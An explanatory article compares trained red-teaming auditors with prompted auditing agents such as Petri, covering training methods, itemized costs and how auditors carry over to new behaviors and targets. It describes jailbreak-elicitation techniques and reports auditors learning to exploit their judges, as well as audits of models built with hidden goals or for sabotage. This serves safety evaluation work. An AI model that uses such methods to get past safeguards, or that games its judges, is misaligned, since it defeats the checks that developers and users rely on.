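# Training specialized AI auditors or prompting frontier models: costs and scaling

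## What is a trained auditor, and what is a prompted auditing agent?

An automated auditor is a language model that searches another language model for unwanted behavior, such as false claims, flattery, help with crimes or cheating on a programming task. AI companies and outside evaluators use automated auditors because people can write and read only a small fraction of the possible conversations with a model. A laboratory can get an auditor in two main ways. It can train a model specially for the job, which costs a lot at the start and little afterwards. Or it can give written instructions and some tools to a general model, often a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and pay to run that model for every audit.

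Suppose a developer wants to know whether some ordinary question will lead a model to repeat the misconception that bulls charge at a matador's cape because the color red angers them. The model being tested is the target. A second model, the auditor, writes the question. A third, the judge, reads the target's response and scores how strongly it supports the misconception. One complete attempt, from the auditor's question to the judge's score, is a rollout.

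Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, along with some 3,600 other pairs of a question and a popular wrong answer. Without mentioning red, their auditor asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), replied that the cape's movement and color both stimulate the bull's instinct to attack.

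Some authors call the auditor an investigator, an attacker or a red-team model, and the judge a verifier or a classifier. The judge is a weak point. Li and colleagues found that in some cases an auditor earned a high score by exploiting the judge. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used three judge models and found only moderate agreement among them, between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

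### Why the search is hard

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of twenty tokens, which is too many to try, and nearly all of them are gibberish. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) lists three other difficulties in finding prompts that produce a given behavior. Such prompts are sparse. Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot approach a solution in small steps as it could with a continuous quantity. Each test also requires running the target model, which costs money.

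An auditor can also find prompts that work but are worthless. For example, it can get a target to state that red angers bulls by telling the target to repeat that sentence. Some of the auditors that Li and colleagues trained drifted toward this trick, and part of their method penalizes strategies that the auditor has already found. The auditor therefore has to find a varied set of natural prompts, which is much harder than finding one prompt with a high score.

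### Three ways to pay for it

The most direct approach is to run a new search for each behavior. Jones and colleagues use a formula that scores a prompt and an output together. The score might be high, for example, when the prompt names a celebrity in inoffensive words and the output is toxic. Their algorithm changes one token at a time, choosing the replacement that most improves the score, and cycles through the positions until the target produces the output. Running the target on every candidate token would be too slow, so the algorithm ranks the whole vocabulary with a faster approximation and computes exact scores only for the top few. A new behavior needs only a new formula, but the search has to start from scratch.

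Training an auditor moves that computation to the start. During training, the auditor receives descriptions of thousands of behaviors and writes prompts to elicit them, and the training procedure reinforces the prompts that work. Li and colleagues first train the auditor to imitate example prompts. After training, the auditor only has to generate a few short pieces of text for each new behavior.

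The name for this is amortization. As Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains, the word generally means spreading out costs, and in machine learning it means spreading the computation of a search over many similar problems. Write b for a behavior, x for a prompt and J(b, x) for the judge's score of the target's response to x. A search from scratch solves

x*(b) = the x that maximizes J(b, x)

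separately for every b. An amortized method learns one function that goes straight from b to a good x, and chooses its weights so that J is high on average over many behaviors. If a fresh search costs S, then n behaviors cost n × S. With a trained auditor they cost F + n × c, where F is the fixed cost of training and c the cost per audit.

Amortization can save a lot of time. In an example from Amos, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. But the example uses a small model of handwritten digits, and its solutions are continuous quantities. Amos says full amortization tends to work best when the solutions are predictable, the space of solutions is fairly small and the problems do not vary too much. Prompts for arbitrary misbehavior do not fit any of these conditions well. In practice,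 auditors therefore still do some search after training. Li and colleagues draw 25 candidate prompts for each behavior and check them against the target, so c includes 25 attempts.

Jones and colleagues say that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could be prohibitively expensive when there are many behaviors to test, and that running a new optimization for each behavior is cheaper. Li and colleagues say that running a new optimization each time is the more expensive option. These claims are mostly compatible because they concern trained models that take different inputs. The fine-tuned auditors that existed in 2023 each targeted one broad kind of harm, so a new kind required new training. If an auditor instead reads a description of the behavior, one training run can cover thousands of behaviors, provided that the auditor's skill carries over to descriptions it has not seen.

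A prompted auditing agent is a general model that follows written instructions, with no search algorithm and no change to any weights. Given an instruction such as "find out whether this model repeats myths about animals", it makes a plan, sends the target a message, reads the response and decides what to try next. In Anthropic's tool Petri, the auditor can also invent a system prompt, simulate the results of tools the target believes it is using, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. If a blunt question about bulls gets a correct answer, the agent might pose as a teacher preparing a lesson on Spain. This reasoning costs money, and the agent has to repeat it in the next audit because its weights don't retain what it learned.

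People can give a prompted agent a sort of memory by putting earlier findings into its instructions. Slater and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors of coding agents. When the auditor could read records of the target's performance on a related test, it became better at eliciting reward hacking (satisfying a task by an unintended workaround) in all four pairings of auditor and target. In one pairing, its score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A summary of that test, without any records, produced most of the gain. They found no consistent effect for two other behaviors. A prompted agent's results evidently depend a good deal on the text it is given, and prompting has a small fixed cost because somebody has to write and test that text.

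### A short history

Trained auditors came first. In 2022, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues used DeepMind's model Gopher to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on the same model, then trained the question writer to draw such replies more often. In 2023, Jones and colleagues and Zou and colleagues published methods for optimizing individual prompts. The method by Zou and colleagues, GCG, became a standard point of comparison for attacks on safety-trained models. Both of today's approaches took shape in 2025. Li and colleagues trained auditors that take a description of a behavior as input. Anthropic presented three prompted agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* in July and released Petri in October. It has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

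### Training and size are separate choices

An auditor's size is independent of whether it is trained or prompted. Both small and large models can work from instructions alone or be trained further, and researchers have tried all four combinations. Discussions of cost, though, tend to compare a small trained auditor with a large prompted one.

| | Small auditor | Frontier-sized auditor, for its date |
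|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Gopher 7B (Perez and colleagues) | Gopher 280B (Perez and colleagues); GPT-5.6 Sol (Slater and colleagues) |
| Trained | Llama auditors of 8B and 1B (Li and colleagues) | Gopher 280B after reinforcement learning (Perez and colleagues) |

The oldest of these studies is still useful because it fills three of the four cells with the same target and the same classifier as judge. With a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, the 280B (280-billion-parameter) auditor drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time and the 7B auditor 4.3%, so a 40-fold difference in size made little difference to the result. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the auditor for each success, raised the 280B model's rate more than elevenfold, to 42.3%. It also made the questions less varied. The trained model found that asking people what they would do if they were invisible worked well,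 and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

Model size may still matter. A request for a list of questions gives a more capable model little room to use its abilities, and *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found across more than 600 attacker-target pairs that more capable models attack better. Prompting can also involve more or less effort. When Perez and colleagues added previously successful questions to the 7B model's prompt as examples, its success rate rose from 4.3% to as much as 13.4%, slightly above the 11.7% for questions written by paid human adversaries.

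*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) compared an 8B model before and after training, and found that training improved its attacks even for goals absent from the training set. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training on a much larger scale, in which OpenAI used as much computation as in some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Even after this training, GPT-Red queries its target repeatedly within one attempt.

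A trained auditor can cost more to run than a prompted one. The price per token depends largely on the model's size, and the number of tokens depends on how long the auditor works and how many attempts it makes. When a trained 8B auditor costs less per audit than a prompted frontier model, part of the saving comes from the smaller model size. Prompting the same 8B model would give that part of the saving without any training.

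### What counts as one audit

Prices also need a unit, and the literature has at least three.

The smallest unit of auditing is a single prompt with its response. Li and colleagues work at this level, with prompts of at most 128 tokens. But they count a misconception as elicited if any of 25 prompts succeeds, so one audit could mean one prompt or all 25. At 25 prompts each, their 3,600 pairings come to 90,000 short exchanges.

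The conversation in an audit runs to 30 turns by default in the current version of Petri, according to the documentation of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and a full default run covers more than 170 scenarios. Slater and colleagues allowed 60 turns. The auditor may need several turns to set the scene before it asks anything of interest. Because of this setup, which a single-prompt auditor never does, a conversation can reach behavior that no single question brings out.

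An open-ended investigation is larger still, and it produces guesses about a hidden behavior. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the target has one of 14 hidden behaviors, and the auditor does not know what it is looking for. The auditor, a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens itself. It then submits ten guesses and succeeds if one of them is right. In one version, the researchers first ran Petri on the target with 106 different scenarios, each an audit of the previous size, and the auditor could consult the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behavior.

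What one counts as part of an auditor can affect its apparent quality as well as its price. Anthropic's investigator agent of July 2025 uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate was 42%. Both figures describe the system fairly, but the second is for a much larger and more expensive setup. A complete audit before a model's release is larger still and includes human labor. In a trial that Anthropic reported in January 2026, the automated agent alone exposed one of three models built to commit sabotage, and the other two were found only because a person read the highest-scoring transcripts.

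If a prompt cost one cent and an investigation cost ten dollars, you couldn't tell from those prices alone which was the better buy. The two do different jobs, since a prompt tests for a behavior that somebody has already described, and an investigation may find and describe a new one. For auditors that do the same job, cost per distinct, confirmed finding is a fairer measure than cost per run, as long as the total includes failed attempts, the judge's work and the target's responses.

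## What does it cost to train an auditor and then run it?

The fixed cost of a trained auditor includes everything a laboratory pays before the first audit, and the cost per audit includes the auditor's prompts, the target's responses and the judge's scores. Li and colleagues describe the training in detail but give no hours or prices. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of costs in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They trained small auditors to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

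### How the training works

It is hard to find a prompt that leads to a given response, but easy to run the target on a prompt and get its response. Li and colleagues exploit this asymmetry by reversing each prompt-response pair, which gives them a worked example of finding the prompt from the response.

The first step is therefore to take prompts from an existing collection, run the target on each one and save the pairs. This requires no labeling and no judge. In one version, Li and colleagues used 110,163 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In another, they used 1,049,476 from UltraChat, whose conversations are synthetic. For a test on ordinary web text, they used a million passages.

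In the second step, they fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to predict the prompt from the response, in one pass through the data. The resulting auditor writes prompts on the right subject, but these often fail to produce the response the auditor was given.

The third step reinforces the prompts that work. The auditor writes several prompts for one wanted response (five in the web-text test), and the target's probabilities show how likely that response is after each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of these prompts to adjust the auditor's weights so that the better prompt becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. The improved auditor can write new prompts for another round. This step needs far less data than the fine-tuning, with 5,000 wanted responses in the tests of harmful output and 25,000 in the web-text test.

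The whole procedure aims to maximize

L = R + β₁ × H(auditor) − β₂ × H(auditor, target)

R, the reward for success, is the average of log p(y | x), where y is a wanted response, x is a prompt the auditor writes to elicit it, and p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives exactly y after x. The logarithm is zero if y is certain and becomes more negative as y becomes less likely.

H(auditor) is the auditor's entropy, the average of −log q(x | y), where q(x | y) is the probability that the auditor writes prompt x when given y. Entropy is high when the auditor spreads probability over many prompts. H(auditor, target) is the average of −log p(x), which is high when the target assigns a low probability to the prompt, as it does with gibberish. Subtracting this term favors natural language. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and naturalness count relative to success.

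If both weights equal 1, the best possible auditor generates each prompt with the probability that it came before the response y, according to the target's own model of text. In effect, the auditor infers a likely prompt from the response.

DPO has a single weight for both terms, so it cannot promote variety without also changing the pressure toward natural text. This is one reason why auditors drift toward asking the target to repeat a sentence. The fourth step deals with the problem by running DPO again with a different reward,

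log p(y | x) − λ × log q′(x | y)

where q′ is the combined auditor from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. A prompt that earlier auditors would readily have written now earns less. In the web-text test, the first round mostly learned to repeat the wanted text, the second learned to open with a table of facts, and the third learned to write passages that lead naturally into it. The final auditor is a mixture of all the rounds. Li and colleagues found little further gain after about four.

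In the web-text test, these later steps took less computation than the number of prompts suggests, because the target did not have to write anything. Computing the probability of an existing response takes one pass through the model, whereas writing a response takes one pass per token. This saving requires access to the target's probabilities, which a developer has for its own model. The training on harmful requests saved less, because there the target also wrote responses of up to 256 tokens for a judge to score. If each of the four rounds in the web-text test used all 25,000 responses and five prompts for each, the target scored 500,000 prompts. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with eight GPUs (the processors on which language models run).

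A behavior described in words, such as supporting the myth about bulls, has no fixed response to aim at. Li and colleagues split the problem between two models. One reads the description and writes a response that the judge would accept, and the other writes a prompt to elicit that response from the target. Reinforcing the first model requires the judge but not the target, and the reverse is true for the second. The split also improved the results. A single model trained directly on the judge's score did no better than the version with fine-tuning alone.

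### What the training achieved

The auditor elicited 85% of the 3,600 misconceptions within 25 prompts each. It had reached most of that success rate before any reinforcement learning. The table shows the auditor's success rate within 25 prompts after the second step and after all the training.

| Behavior sought | Fine-tuning only | All training |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a misconception | 81.7% | 85.2% |
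| Showing a symptom from a manual of mental disorders | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 42% | 98% |
| Producing an exact harmful sentence | 2.6% | 97.7% |

Reinforcement added only about four or five percentage points for the first two behaviors, which the target does not strongly resist. It made a very large difference for the last two, which developers train models to avoid. A laboratory looking mainly for false claims may therefore be able to skip reinforcement, the more complicated part of the training. However, Li and colleagues did not test an ordinary prompted Llama on the misconceptions, so their results do not show how much the fine-tuning itself contributed.

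The 85% figure also depends heavily on the number of attempts. When Li and colleagues combined three rounds of their auditor and used 75 prompts for each misconception instead of 25, they reached 93%, so tripling the attempts only halved the number of misconceptions missed. If every misconception were equally easy to elicit and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per prompt would give 85% after 25 attempts and 99.7% after 75. Some misconceptions are thus much harder to elicit than others.

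Li and colleagues trained a much smaller auditor, with 1 billion parameters, to attack the same 8B target. It elicited 100% of the exact harmful sentences and 84% of the harmful behaviors, while an 8B auditor elicited 99% and 100%. For the sentences, the small auditor needed ten rounds of DPO and the larger one needed four. As a rough rule, a model with one-eighth of the parameters needs one-eighth of the computation per token, so the small auditor's ten rounds would still use about a third as much computation as the larger one's four. But the target would have to score two and a half times as many prompts if the rounds were equally large. Whether training the small auditor takes less computation overall therefore depends on the size of the target.

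### An itemized bill

Burzyński and colleagues used a simpler loop with full rollouts. At each step, a 9-billion-parameter auditor, Qwen3.5-9B, writes 64 prompts for one behavior. The target writes a full answer to each prompt, and the judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scores the answers from 0 to 100. The training algorithm then reinforces prompts whose answers scored above their group's average. A run of 400 steps therefore contains 25,600 rollouts.

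The researchers priced two kinds of training run. In a curriculum run, the auditor practices on easier, modified versions of the target before it works on the real one. In a propensity-bound run, the auditor receives a substitute reward, calculated using a modified target, that can reflect progress before the auditor has any real success.

| | Curriculum, own server | Curriculum, shared server | Propensity bound |
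|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Auditor (writing and training) | $27 | $27 | $24 |
| Judge | $6 | $6 | $15 |
| Target's responses | $35 | $12 | $31 |
| Total | $68 | $45 | $70 |
| Target and judge, share of total | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| Cost per rollout | 0.27 cents | 0.18 cents | 0.27 cents |

In the runs that cost $68 and $70, more than half of the money went to the target and the judge, neither of which is trained. The target is expensive partly because rented GPUs are billed by the hour, whether or not they are fully busy. The $68 run used two A100 GPUs for 11 hours at $1.59 an hour each. When three training runs shared one server, steps took about as long as before and the rent for each run fell to a third. The auditor then became the largest expense.

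Sharing GPUs does not always bring the total down to $45. The propensity-bound runs cost more, even with twelve runs sharing two large B200s, because each prompt required two long responses, averaging 2,200 and 2,700 tokens, and another pass to compute probabilities. The judge also had to check up to three texts per prompt.

Both methods need modified targets, which cost about $25 to prepare for Gemma and $9 for gpt-oss-120b, or about $35 in all. The researchers could reuse them in every run against the same target. Training one auditor on several behaviors at once cost about $200 per run.

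The number of rollouts also affects the cost. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many queries to the target different methods need. One task was to get a model to admit a mistake when its earlier answer had been correct. Auditors trained by reinforcement learning on their own exchanges with the target reached average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks, with only a few thousand queries for each. Fine-tuning on existing exchanges worked across different test objectives on two of the three tasks. It was less efficient for a single known objective, but its data can be reused for many objectives, which spreads the cost of collecting it.

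The fixed cost can also be far higher, as with GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model.

### The cost of each audit

Burzyński and colleagues test a trained auditor on a behavior with 256 rollouts, which cost $0.53. Of this, $0.23 pays for the target's responses and $0.30 for the judge. The figure excludes all other costs, including that of generating the auditor's prompts.

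The training cost gives a rough upper limit for that missing item. Four steps of a curriculum run also contain 256 prompts, and the auditor's share of their cost is $0.27, including weight updates. Writing 256 prompts without updates should therefore cost less than $0.27, and the whole test less than $0.80, or about 0.3 cents per rollout.

At those rates, trying 25 prompts for one behavior would cost 5 to 8 cents. All 90,000 exchanges in the misconception test would cost about $190 to $280 with a target and judge of this size. These prices assume a laboratory has enough work to keep its GPUs busy. Someone who rents a server for a single behavior will pay more per rollout.

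Most of this cost would be the same for a prompted auditor that made the same 256 attempts, because it would need as many responses from the target and scores from the judge. A trained auditor can save money by writing its prompts more cheaply or by needing fewer attempts. Needing fewer attempts matters more in this example, because the target and judge account for at least two-thirds of the total. Replacing the 9B auditor with a 1B one would hardly change the total, and would raise it if the smaller model needed many more attempts.

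### Results on held-out behaviors

A low cost per audit is useful only if the auditor can handle new behaviors without new training. Burzyński and colleagues tested this with 47 behaviors from a set that the research organization Transluce had used for training runs in September 2025. They trained each auditor on eight and held out the other 39. The table shows how often a single prompt succeeded on the held-out behaviors, averaged over three training runs. A response counted as a success only if it scored the full 100.

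| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, on the unmodified target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The auditors' skill carried over. Spread across all 47 behaviors, a $200 training run costs about $4 per behavior, compared with $45 to $70 for a separate run on each. The rates are measured more strictly than the 85% reported by Li and colleagues, because the auditor gets one attempt instead of 25.

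The held-out behaviors were closely related to the eight in training, though. All 47 are requests for dangerous technical information about a narrow range of materials, so success here is weak evidence that the same auditor could find flattery or cheating on a programming task.

The choice of method mattered much more for Gemma than for gpt-oss-120b. Against gpt-oss-120b, direct training did about as well as the curriculum, without the expense of a modified target. Against Gemma, two of the three direct runs had almost no success. If all 64 prompts in a group score zero, the algorithm has no better prompt to reinforce, and a run can use up its whole budget without the auditor learning anything. Training on several behaviors can help because the easier ones produce the first successes, which may then help the auditor with the harder ones.

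The judge adds uncertainty to all of these rates. Burzyński and colleagues had five other models apply the same scoring rules to responses from the single-behavior runs. These models agreed with the original judge on 78% to 90% of pass/fail decisions. When the original judge scored the same responses twice, its decisions matched 93% of the time. The original judge is gpt-oss-120b, and it was more lenient than all five other models toward responses from gpt-oss-120b and stricter than most of them toward Gemma's. The real difference between the two targets may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, or even reversed.

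### Costs outside the bill

The prices of about $50 for a single-behavior run and $200 for a multi-behavior run assume that somebody already knows how to set up the run. Burzyński and colleagues needed 108 single-behavior runs and 18 multi-behavior runs for their main comparisons, which comes to about $9,000 at their round figures, before any tuning. They were comparing three methods, so a laboratory that wanted only one auditor would need far fewer runs, but still more than one.

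Failed runs are a large part of the difference. The $70 figure for propensity-bound training is the average cost of twelve single-behavior runs against gpt-oss-120b. Together, those runs cost about $840 and produced almost no successful prompts. But the same method gave the best results when the researchers trained on eight behaviors at once. They had not expected this, and they tried to explain it with further experiments, with limited success. A team choosing a method in advance could easily have picked the wrong one for its purpose.

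Tuning is expensive for the same reason. Before those runs, Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 settings of the propensity-bound method on one behavior. Fifteen produced no successes, one succeeded on fewer than 1% of prompts, and the best succeeded on 20%. At $50 each, the search cost around $850. Li and colleagues also had to search for a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). They ran up to 15 rounds of DPO and kept the best, because too many rounds could make an auditor suddenly write gibberish.

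Larger projects that kept full records show a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours spent developing a family of language models. In the stages after pretraining, which most resemble training an auditor, they took more than 91%. According to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), final training accounted for less than 4% of the computation behind the speech model Moshi, while design and tuning took 71% and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. If an auditor's final run cost $200, its total computation would cost more than $2,200 at the post-pretraining proportions in the first paper and more than $5,000 at Moshi's. These projects were developing new models, so their ratios are probably too high for a team that follows a published recipe.

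Staff time can easily cost more than all of this. In a 2026 experiment on a different training problem, Anthropic had two researchers spend seven days tuning four existing methods. If they worked eight hours a day at an assumed $100 an hour, their time cost $11,200, more than the estimate for all of Burzyński and colleagues' main runs. AI agents may reduce this expense. In the same experiment, nine automated researchers worked for a total of 800 hours at about $22 an hour, including computation, and got much better results than the two people. But they still cost roughly $18,000 in total. The task also had a score that a computer could check, whereas an auditor's success is harder to measure.

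The judge may be the most important cost to get right, because the auditor will learn to exploit its mistakes during reinforcement learning. Burzyński and colleagues paid only $6 for judging in a curriculum run because their judge was an open model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.17 per million output tokens. About two-thirds of the judge calls checked that the auditor had not cheated, for example with a prompt that already contained the answer.

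A commercial judge can account for most of the training cost. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports the cost of training a small therapy chatbot with the same kind of loop. The run had 17,920 rollouts and cost about $700, of which $576 went to the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that model's list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the judge in the $68 auditor run would have cost about $540 instead of $6.

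Checking facts costs even more. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a project to make a model's answers more accurate, and estimates that a judge with web search would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone over 300 training steps. The researchers instead built a reward from the model's internal features, which cost about $3,800 over the same number of steps. They also checked more than 500 examples by hand. At the same price of $35 per thousand searches, one search per rollout would add $896 to an auditor run of 25,600 rollouts. The misconception test avoids this expense because its wrong answers are known in advance, but an auditor looking for new false claims could not avoid it.

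A laboratory can also check a judge for weaknesses before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will learn to exploit. Auditing the judge took about 12 hours on one modest GPU, and the full study, including the training runs that tested the predictions, took about 242 GPU-hours. At the $1.59 an hour that Burzyński and colleagues paid for an A100, the full study would cost about $385. Checking first is worth the money if it prevents even a few wasted runs, since an auditor that has learned to exploit its judge may have to be retrained from the start. Experts still need to review the final results. Burzyński and colleagues note that judges can agree and still be wrong, and that confidence in their scores would probably require human experts, whose time is not included in the costs given here.

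## Can one training run serve many behaviors and many target models?

A trained auditor saves money only if its owner can reuse it on new behaviors, on new targets, or on the same target after an update. Trained auditors do well on new behaviors that closely resemble the ones in training, but much worse on others. Their success rate on new targets ranges from almost as high as on the original target to zero, and a single patch to the target can make an auditor nearly useless.

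### New behaviors

Burzyński and colleagues trained auditors on eight behaviors, and these auditors did well on 39 held-out ones, but all of the behaviors were much alike. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a harder test. They took 21 goals from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, and trained an 8B auditor on 15 of them, most of which involve offensive content such as insults, threats and slurs. The six held-out goals involve code, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that do not exist.

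The auditor takes each goal as a plain-language description. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, first expands the description into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes/no questions for the judge. Combining the examples with the disguises gave 36,220 training inputs. A new goal needs only a new description, which the larger model can expand. The table shows how often the auditor's prompts succeeded.

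| Goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 training goals, new inputs | 33.9% | 85% |
| Six held-out goals | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Another version of the auditor, which had practiced on a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals.

If all goals were equally hard and attempts were independent, the untrained model would need about 4.6 prompts to succeed as often as the trained model does with one on the training goals. On the held-out goals, it would need only about 1.5, or two to match the better version of the trained model.

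The scoring may explain part of the contrast. A language model judged the results for the training goals, while garak's detectors, which mostly search for fixed text patterns, judged those for the held-out goals. The detectors missed some responses that contained the code in question. On some held-out goals, both the trained and the untrained auditor scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal's details when expanding it, so the auditors pursued something the detector did not look for. When a new goal is described in plain language, checking the expanded version before running the audit could catch such changes. Padmakumar and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

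More training can make an auditor less reusable. The auditor did best on its training goals after three passes through the data, but its results on some held-out goals peaked earlier. Each pass took about 15 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, so the last two used about 480 GPU-hours and probably made the auditor worse at some held-out goals. A laboratory that wants a general auditor should test it on behaviors outside the training set to decide when to stop training.

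Training an auditor on many goals may also improve its work on each of them. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained auditors on one goal at a time, with a garak detector as the judge, the attacks were simpler and the auditors exploited the detector more. The malware auditor learned to make a vague request for a script, which counted as a success because the detector only checked for code. When the researchers used 15 goals and judged each with its own set of questions, they found no significant exploitation of this kind. But they had changed both the judge and the number of goals, so either change could explain the improvement.

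Huang and colleagues compared a shared auditor with auditors trained for one task each. For each target, they fine-tuned a 4B model on 140,000 real conversations and used it for three tasks: getting the target to admit a mistake it had not made, getting it to ignore a preference the user had stated earlier, and eliciting harmful text. The shared auditors averaged about 10%, 0% and 13% on these tasks, against 45%, 19% and 77% for the single-task auditors. On the second task, the shared auditors did worse than a 4B model without such training, which averaged about 8% with only written instructions.

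The shared auditors needed 10 to 100 times as much training data as the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that shared auditors could still be more efficient above about 100 test objectives. This can only hold for objectives on which the shared auditor has some success. Reuse is much easier within a single behavior. Auditors trained on only one of the 73 conversations in the first task succeeded on about 30% of the whole set on average, although the result depended heavily on which conversation was used.

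### The amortization gap

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off in variational inference, which approximates probability distributions that are too hard to calculate exactly. The comparison is close because Li and colleagues designed their auditors as a form of amortized inference.

Suppose a model describes each image x with a few hidden variables z, such as the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit. For a given image, a statistician wants p(z | x), the probability of each combination of hidden values. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution q, such as a bell curve, with adjustable parameters λ. Optimizing λ separately for each image gives the best values for that image, λ*. Amortized inference instead trains a single network, with weights φ, to predict suitable parameters for any image in one step.

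*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the network's total error into two parts:

KL[q(z | x; φ) ‖ p(z | x)] = A + B

A = KL[q(z; λ*) ‖ p(z | x)]

B = KL[q(z | x; φ) ‖ p(z | x)] − KL[q(z; λ*) ‖ p(z | x)]

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical. A is the approximation gap, the error that remains even with the best possible parameters, because a bell curve may have the wrong shape. B is the amortization gap, the extra error from using the shared network instead of optimizing for this particular image.

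An auditor has a similar gap. Write J(b, x) again for the judge's score, x*(b) for the best prompt for behavior b, and f(b) for the prompt that the trained auditor writes. The gap for b is then

J(b, x*(b)) − J(b, f(b))

Auditors can also have an approximation gap. An auditor that can send only one short prompt will miss any behavior that appears only after several turns of conversation, even with extra training on that behavior.

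*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both gaps by optimizing separately for each of up to 1,000 images and comparing the results with those of a shared network. With the simplest approximation, the amortization gap's share of the total error rose as the images became harder to model, from 48% on handwritten digits to 58% on pictures of clothing and 72% on simplified color photographs. A larger network reduced the gap on the clothing pictures by about a quarter, from 4.22 to 3.09 units. If auditors behave similarly, a larger auditor should lose less by being shared, but the gap could still be considerable because behaviors and prompts vary much more than small pictures do.

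Statisticians narrow the gap by doing extra work on each case. They can draw several samples from the shared network's distribution and weight them by how well they fit, and more samples give a better estimate. They can also start from the network's answer and optimize it further. According to *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024), optimizing case by case can reduce the gap substantially but takes more computation each time. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) proposes a second network that adjusts the shared one for each input, which avoids the repeated optimization steps.

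For an auditor, the equivalent of drawing several samples is to write several prompts and keep the best. If each prompt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each prompt has a 5% chance of success, 25 prompts have a 72% chance of at least one success. If each has a 0.1% chance, 25 prompts have only a 2.5% chance. Making more attempts therefore works well when the shared auditor is already fairly good at a behavior, but poorly when it hardly ever succeeds. More attempts also help an untrained auditor, so training gives less of an advantage when both auditors can make many attempts.

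When sampling fails, the remaining option is to train the auditor further on the specific case. The gain may be large, since the single-task auditors of Huang and colleagues needed only a few thousand queries to the target to reach the much higher success rates above. But those auditors started from an untrained model and learned from their own successes, whereas the shared ones only imitated existing conversations. The difference in results therefore reflects the training method as well as the amortization gap, so we can't infer from it how quickly a shared auditor would improve with a little extra training.

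### New targets

In a September 2025 study, the research organization Transluce trained an 8B auditor in under 18 hours on two machines with eight GPUs each, or at most 288 GPU-hours. Closed target models are available to outsiders only through their developers' paid APIs, so Transluce also spent $1,000 to $2,000 on API calls for each one, and up to $5,000 to $10,000 for flagship models.

At the $1.59 an hour that Burzyński and colleagues paid for an A100, 288 GPU-hours would cost about $460. Even at twice that price, the GPUs would cost less than the API calls for a single closed target, so those calls are the main expense of adding one. An auditor that already works on a new target avoids this expense. Transluce's auditors carried over to targets they had not trained against, but only weakly to the most resistant ones. Those needed further training, so reuse saves the least on the targets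 that cost the most to audit.

An older experiment with open models shows that the variety of an auditor's prompts matters a lot. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained auditors to draw harmful responses from a small version of Google's open model Gemma, then sent 1,024 prompts from each auditor to other models. One auditor, trained with a method that rewards variety, wrote many different prompts, while another, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, wrote almost the same prompt every time. The table shows how often their prompts drew a harmful response.

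| Target | Varied auditor | Repetitive auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B (training target) | 85% | 98% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B (its next version) | 77% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 68% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23% | 0% |

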